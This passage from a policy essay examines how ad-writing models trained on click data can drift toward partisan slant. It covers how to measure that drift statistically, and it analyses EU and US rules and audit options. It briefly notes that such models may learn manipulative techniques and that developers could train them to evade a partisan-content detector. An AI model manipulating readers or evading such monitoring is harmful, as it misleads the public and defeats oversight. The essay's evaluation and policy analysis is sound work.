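n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the partisan shares before and after training. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 ads per version.

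| Rise in partisan share | Ads needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 5% to 7% | about 2,200 |
| 2.5% to 3.5% | about 4,600 |
| 5% to 6% | about 8,150 |

These figures treat every ad as independent. Ads for the same product tend to resemble each other, so one ad for each of 2,200 products is better than 100 ads for each of 22.

Scoring mistakes also increase the number of ads needed. Suppose the raters catch 80% of partisan ads and wrongly flag 3% of the others. A true rise from 5% to 7% would then look like a rise from 6.9% to 8.4%, and detecting it would take about 4,700 ads per version. Language models could score that many cheaply, but people would have to check a sample.

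The evaluator should report left-leaning and right-leaning ads separately. If 4% of ads leaned left and 1% leaned right before training, and training reversed those figures, the partisan share would stay at 5% despite a large shift. Splitting the results requires more data. If the 5% were evenly divided, a rise to 7% could mean that each side rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, which takes about 4,600 ads to detect. If a model tailors ads to its readers, the evaluator also needs to test it separately for each audience.

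Delivery software may show partisan ads more or less often than other ads, so a full test would also weight each ad by its number of views.

### What counts as neutral

Comparing a model with itself avoids having to define a perfectly neutral ad, but raters still have to decide which ads are partisan. They may disagree about an ad with the line "Bring back American factories". One check is to show some raters an ad that blames Democrats and others the same ad blaming Republicans. If the two versions get different scores, the raters' own politics may be affecting the results.

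The comparison also doesn't show whether the original model was neutral. If it leaned left, a shift to the right could bring it closer to the centre. The evaluator should therefore report the slant of each version as well as the change.

Some slant cannot be seen in any single text. Suppose a news app writes accurate headlines about the economy, half of which report bad news. After the app is trained on clicks, the share rises to 60% when one party is in power but stays at 50% under the other. No rater would call any of these headlines partisan. Evaluators could detect the rise by comparing about 385 headlines from before training with 385 from after, all from periods when the first party is in power, but only if they thought to count good and bad news by party. They could also show raters batches of 50 headlines and ask which party each batch favours, which might reveal patterns they had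 not thought to count.

### Who could run the test

Developers have the click records and the model from before and after training, but outsiders usually have neither. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies rarely let researchers study their systems, since the findings could damage the companies' reputations. Twitter published its ranking code in 2023 without the model weights that an auditor would need. Carroll and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis's warning that companies that personalize ads may produce too many versions to monitor or recover. To investigate complaints later, a company would need to save a random sample of the versions as it produces them.

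An evaluator could run the test without a copy of the model. It could send the company 2,200 product descriptions, receive ads from both versions in random order, and have a third party keep the record of which version wrote each ad until the scoring was finished. The company might filter out embarrassing ads before sending them, so the evaluator should also collect some ads that real users see.

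No developer or outside evaluator seems to have published a complete test of this kind in 2025 or 2026, though companies may have run one privately. Meta's test of its ad-writing model did not measure slant, and Cheng and colleagues did not train on real clicks. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in their chatbots in late 2025, but those tests used political prompts, so they would not detect slant that appears only when a model is used to sell something.

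## Laws and platform rules that turn on intent or on effect

No European or American law seems to specifically require a company to test whether training on clicks has made its ads more partisan. If it has, some existing rules could still apply, depending largely on whether they cover the content's effect on people or only its intended purpose.

To compare the rules, suppose a European jacket shop uses an ad-writing tool that a large social media platform has trained on clicks. After training, the tool starts writing ads that blame the governing party for closed factories. The shop's owner has looked only at click counts, and nobody at the platform has checked for political slant.

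### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation whether or not anyone intended it. It covers AI systems that influence people subliminally or in ways that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", if either the aim or the result is a material distortion of their behaviour. The original 2021 draft covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding effects.

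The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban even to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. For example, a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn high scores from the people rating its answers. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation for the first case. Training on clicks could also teach a model these techniques.

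The guidelines, which don't bind courts, make an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It is unclear whether the jacket ad would qualify. Nobody wanted the partisan wording, but training reinforced it because it got clicks, so it isn't an accident in the way a random error is.

That question would probably never come up, because the ban's other conditions exclude nearly all slanted ads. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have made, which goes well beyond lawful persuasion. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Broader harm to society can add to these,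 but the guidelines don't treat a change in political views as a significant harm in itself. Their closest example, under a neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people, is a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence, which is much more serious than an ad that makes readers like a party slightly less.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a shop with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. Both the *provider* that puts an AI system on the market (here, the platform) and the *deployer* that uses it (the shop) can be liable.

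EU consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the guidelines, an authority only has to prove that a sales practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a purchase, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. Consumer law could apply if the ad wrongly implied that the jackets were made locally. But the attack on the governing party would be irrelevant, because the law protects people's decisions as buyers, not as voters.

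### Risks to public debate

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to political side effects because it covers the combined effect of content that may be lawful. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including foreseeable "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing their ranking and advertising systems.

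If training raised the partisan share of a platform's ads from 5% to 7%, every million ads would include 20,000 more partisan ones. A regulator who examined them one at a time might find nothing illegal, but the platform would have good reason to include the increase in its risk assessment. A separate company that made the ad-writing tool would have the same duty only if its own service was large enough. The platform would still have to consider the risk from showing the ads.

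The law doesn't define what counts as a negative effect on civic discourse, and each platform first assesses its own service. Independent auditors then check its compliance every year. A coalition of civil society groups complained in 2025 that the first published assessments focused on harmful posts by users and didn't adequately cover how the platforms' own design contributes to risk.

The Commission has opened cases that could clarify these duties. In December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential election, it began investigating how TikTok handles election risks, including its recommendations and its policies on political ads. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover risks from its ranking system, including the switch to one based on Grok. Opening a case doesn't show that a platform broke the law. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million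 against X, in December 2025. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of ads and obstacles to researchers' access to data, all of which are much easier to prove than damage to public debate.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter is meant for the most capable models, and developers who sign it agree to assess four specified risks. One is "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Meta refused to sign, and its ad-writing model, AdLlama, is far smaller than the models the chapter is meant for. The word "strategic" also suggests a deliberate campaign. A developer could meet this commitment by measuring how persuasive its model is when told to persuade, without checking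 whether the model gives a political slant to ads for ordinary products such as jackets.

### When an ad counts as political

The EU's regulation on political advertising depends much more on purpose. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting political advertising*, it has applied in full since October 10, 2025, and requires political ads to carry a clear label and show who paid for them and how much.

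Under the EU's rules on political advertising, an ad is political if it is by or for a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or if it is "liable and designed to influence" the outcome of an election, voting behaviour or legislation (Mondaq, *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising*). The Commission's 2021 proposal required only that a message be "liable to influence" these things (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)731*). Lawmakers therefore added a purpose test to this law in the same period that they added an effects test to the AI Act.

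The jacket shop is not a political actor. Its ad could well influence votes, but the owner wanted to sell jackets, so the ad probably isn't "designed" to influence them. This is not certain, because an authority has to infer the owner's purpose. The regulation's list of factors to consider includes the message's content, language, timing, audience and objective. An ad that names the governing party a week before an election could look like a campaign ad. The shop could not rely on the exemption for purely commercial messages, because it appears only in the part of the definition about political actors, where it covers cases such as a politician advertising a family restaurant.

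A partisan video made for advertising revenue is even more likely to fall outside the definition. The message must normally be provided for payment, through in-house activities or as part of a political advertising campaign. The *Draft guidance on political advertising* treats payment and the design of the message as separate elements. Companies that advertise on a YouTube channel usually pay to reach its viewers, not to spread its opinions. An authority might try to treat the video as an in-house activity, but it would still have to show that the video was designed to influence a vote. Editorial content and personal political opinions are also exempt unless somebody pays specifically for them.

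The ghost creators' videos would probably have counted as political ads if a client had commissioned them to attack a candidate in an EU election, but not if the operator made them only for views. Pulse Z, by contrast, criticizes the definition as extremely broad because it covers any paid content designed to influence politics, whoever sponsors it. Both criticisms can be correct, since a rule can burden charities that openly campaign for a law while missing a business that affects politics by accident. The Commission has published guidelines on identifying political ads, which Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* describes as non-binding.

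If Meta classified the jacket ad as political, it would reject the ad in the EU instead of labelling it, because it no longer accepts political ads there. A cautious shop owner might then remove even a line about bringing back local factories.

### Free speech and Section 230

In the United States, the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive ad without proving that the seller meant to deceive, but the deception must matter to customers' decisions about the product. A false "Made in USA" claim qualifies, while an opinion about who caused factory closures generally does not. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court held that linking a product to a public debate does not turn an ad into fully protected political speech, but this doesn't allow the government to punish a seller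 for its opinion of the Democrats.

Federal campaign rules also don't apply to the shop. They can require a disclaimer on a paid online ad that expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate, but blaming a party for closed factories doesn't do that.

It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects choices made by software. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but it did not decide whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. A platform that ranks purely by predicted clicks might therefore have less protection than one that makes editorial choices. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so that case won't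 produce an appeals court ruling. The question matters less for the jacket ad, because a shop that publishes AI-written text has its own free speech rights.

Section 230, a 1996 law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Facebook when a shop writes its own ad. If Facebook's model writes the ad, the protection is weaker, because the law doesn't cover content that a company is responsible for creating "in whole or in part". A federal appeals court decided in 2024 that Section 230 didn't cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech, but other courts have continued to protect recommendations.

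A company that lost this protection would be liable only if someone showed that the ad broke a law, such as defamation law. A false accusation against a named factory owner might break such a law, but a complaint about Democrats in general almost certainly would not.

In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against deliberately deceptive election deepfakes, one because of Section 230 and the other because of the First Amendment. A law against otherwise lawful political slant in product ads would be harder to defend.

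### Liability for what a model does unintentionally

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would hold AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They consider it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. As of December 4, 2026, it was the only one with sponsors from both parties, and none had become law. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

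The draft probably would not cover political influence from partisan drift, even though it does not require intent. An action "against" a third party suggests an identifiable victim, such as a company whose computers an AI agent breaks into, rather than thousands of people reading a slanted ad. A Democratic candidate might claim to be the victim, but would have to show that ads for jackets had lost them votes, and the existing experiments on votes are too small to settle even much larger questions.

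The sponsors also describe different dangers. A statement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists threats to public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on". Those systems could include elections, but the statement doesn't mention elections or persuasion. The bill is also about frontier models, while a company can train a much smaller model to write ads. To cover political side effects, Congress would have to name them in the bill, and that provision would face a First Amendment challenge.

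Other American proposals and laws have similar limits. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), but a person suing over a slanted ad would presumably still need to show an injury. California's and New York's frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk in terms of death, serious injury or property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

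Some draft laws deliberately avoid regulating speech. The AI LEAD Act, as posted on Congress.wiki, proposes product-liability rules for AI "without implicating expressive speech". The draft Great American AI Act would go further in protecting companies by providing a way to seek redress for unlawful government censorship of AI platforms, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

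### What platforms can do under their own rules

Private platforms can remove content without satisfying the First Amendment or proving anyone's motive. YouTube used its spam rules to remove the 20 channels linked to the ghost creators. These rules cover methods, such as mass production and misleading repetition, and apply equally to attacks on either party. They wouldn't apply to a single carefully made partisan channel or to the jacket shop's ordinary ad.

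YouTube also refuses to share advertising revenue with channels that mass-produce repetitive videos. This should deter operators who are indifferent to politics more than those with political aims. But the rule depends on how a channel makes its videos, so a channel whose videos are original but equally divisive can keep earning.

Rules about false content are usually narrow. YouTube's advertising standards exclude demonstrably false claims that could significantly undermine participation or trust in elections. The claim that Walmart was closing hundreds of Californian stores because of Democratic policies was politically useful to Republicans, but it wasn't about voting. In March 2026, X announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of revenue for 90 days. The penalty gives people who post for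 money a reason to disclose, but it covers only one subject. Extending it to all misleading political content would require X to judge far more disputed claims.

Labels on AI content are easier to apply consistently, but they show a video's origin, not its slant. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic scenes, but not the use of AI to write a script. The ghost creators' actors were real people, so their videos could have gone unlabelled even if a model had written every word. The AI Act also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. According to the Commission's guidelines, visible labels reduce the risk of deception. A label therefore helps a viewer who believes Emily Hart is a real nurse, but is less useful to a reader who already knows that companies use software to write ads.

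In the United States, Meta's rules for political ads come closest to covering the jacket ad. They apply to ads about a political party, whatever the advertiser's purpose, so they should cover an ad that names the Democrats. If the model learned to write "the politicians who sold out our factories" instead, the ad might pass as an ordinary product ad while suggesting the same thing to many readers.

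### Who would be responsible for the jacket ad

| Rule | What triggers it | Would it cover the ad? | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative objective or effect, with significant harm | Almost certainly not | Platform as provider, shop as deployer |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Foreseeable systemic effect | Not one ad, but possibly a general drift | Platform |
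| EU political advertising regulation | Political sponsor, or a message liable and designed to influence a vote | Probably not, though less clear near an election | Mainly the shop as sponsor, with separate duties for the platform |
| EU code of practice | Manipulation risk from the most capable models | Probably not | Developer of the underlying model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A model's unintended action against a third party | Probably not | Developer of the underlying model |
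| Meta's US political ad rules | Political subject | Yes, if it names a party | Shop |

The shop's owner can read the ad but can't tell that the tool has become more partisan for thousands of other shops. The platform can measure that trend, but most of the rules in the table apply to individual ads or to much more serious harm. Only the DSA places a duty, though a vague one, on the company that has the relevant data.

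If the owner had instead read the ad, received complaints about its politics and kept running it, the case under the political advertising regulation would be somewhat stronger. But an owner can know that an ad is partisan without having designed it to influence a vote, so an indifferent owner can fall outside this regulation even after admitting they knew exactly what they published.

### Bans, audits and duties to fix drift

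Lawmakers could ban partisan wording in ads for ordinary products. A ban would be simple to state and would not depend on intent, but it would also forbid a lot of lawful opinion. An American court would very probably strike it down.

A ban on partisan ads enforced by a detector would also block many ads that aren't partisan. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 ads are partisan, and the detector finds 80% of these while wrongly flagging 3% of the rest. It would block 40 partisan ads and about 28 others, so roughly two in five blocked ads would be mistakes. Developers could also train their models to evade the detector. Narrower bans on impersonation or on false claims about a product are easier to justify, but they don't address political slant.

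An audit duty would require large platforms and developers to compare their ad-writing models before and after training on clicks, and to report any change in political slant. Advertisers could still run what they like. The comparison needs a few thousand ads per version, which is little work for a company that trains on millions but could be a real burden for a start-up. The duty should therefore apply only above a certain number of users or ads.

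Companies could still choose products, prompts or raters that favor them, so an outside auditor would have to set the test. This would not require a new profession. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, although nothing suggests that these auditors will examine political slant.

In the United States, a requirement to publish the results might count as compelled speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as extremism and disinformation. A report on political slant would require similar judgements. If Congress instead required companies to keep records and show them to an auditor in confidence, the law might be more likely to survive a court challenge, but the public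 would get less information. In the EU, the Commission could specify that risk assessments under existing DSA duties should include side-effect tests of ad-writing tools.

A duty to fix political drift once a company knows about it is the hardest proposal to design. If companies are liable only for drift they know about, they are safest not looking for it, so the duty would work only alongside compulsory audits. It is also unclear when a model counts as fixed. Returning it to its state before the click training would remove the drift but restore whatever slant it had originally.

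Governments could exploit that uncertainty. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A government can more easily set conditions on what it buys than on what private companies publish, but the order shows why the party in power should not decide what counts as neutral. A duty to fix drift would be safer if it covered only measured changes from a company's own earlier model, used raters from several parties, and applied the same threshold to shifts left and right.

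A platform that found a significant increase in partisan content could label the affected suggestions as politically slanted instead of retraining the model. It could also show the shop a non-partisan version of each one, with that version's expected clicks. Owners would then know about the slant, but some would still choose the partisan ad because it sells. Labeling would therefore reduce partisan content only to the extent that owners care about what their ads say, whereas retraining would also change the ads of owners who never read them.
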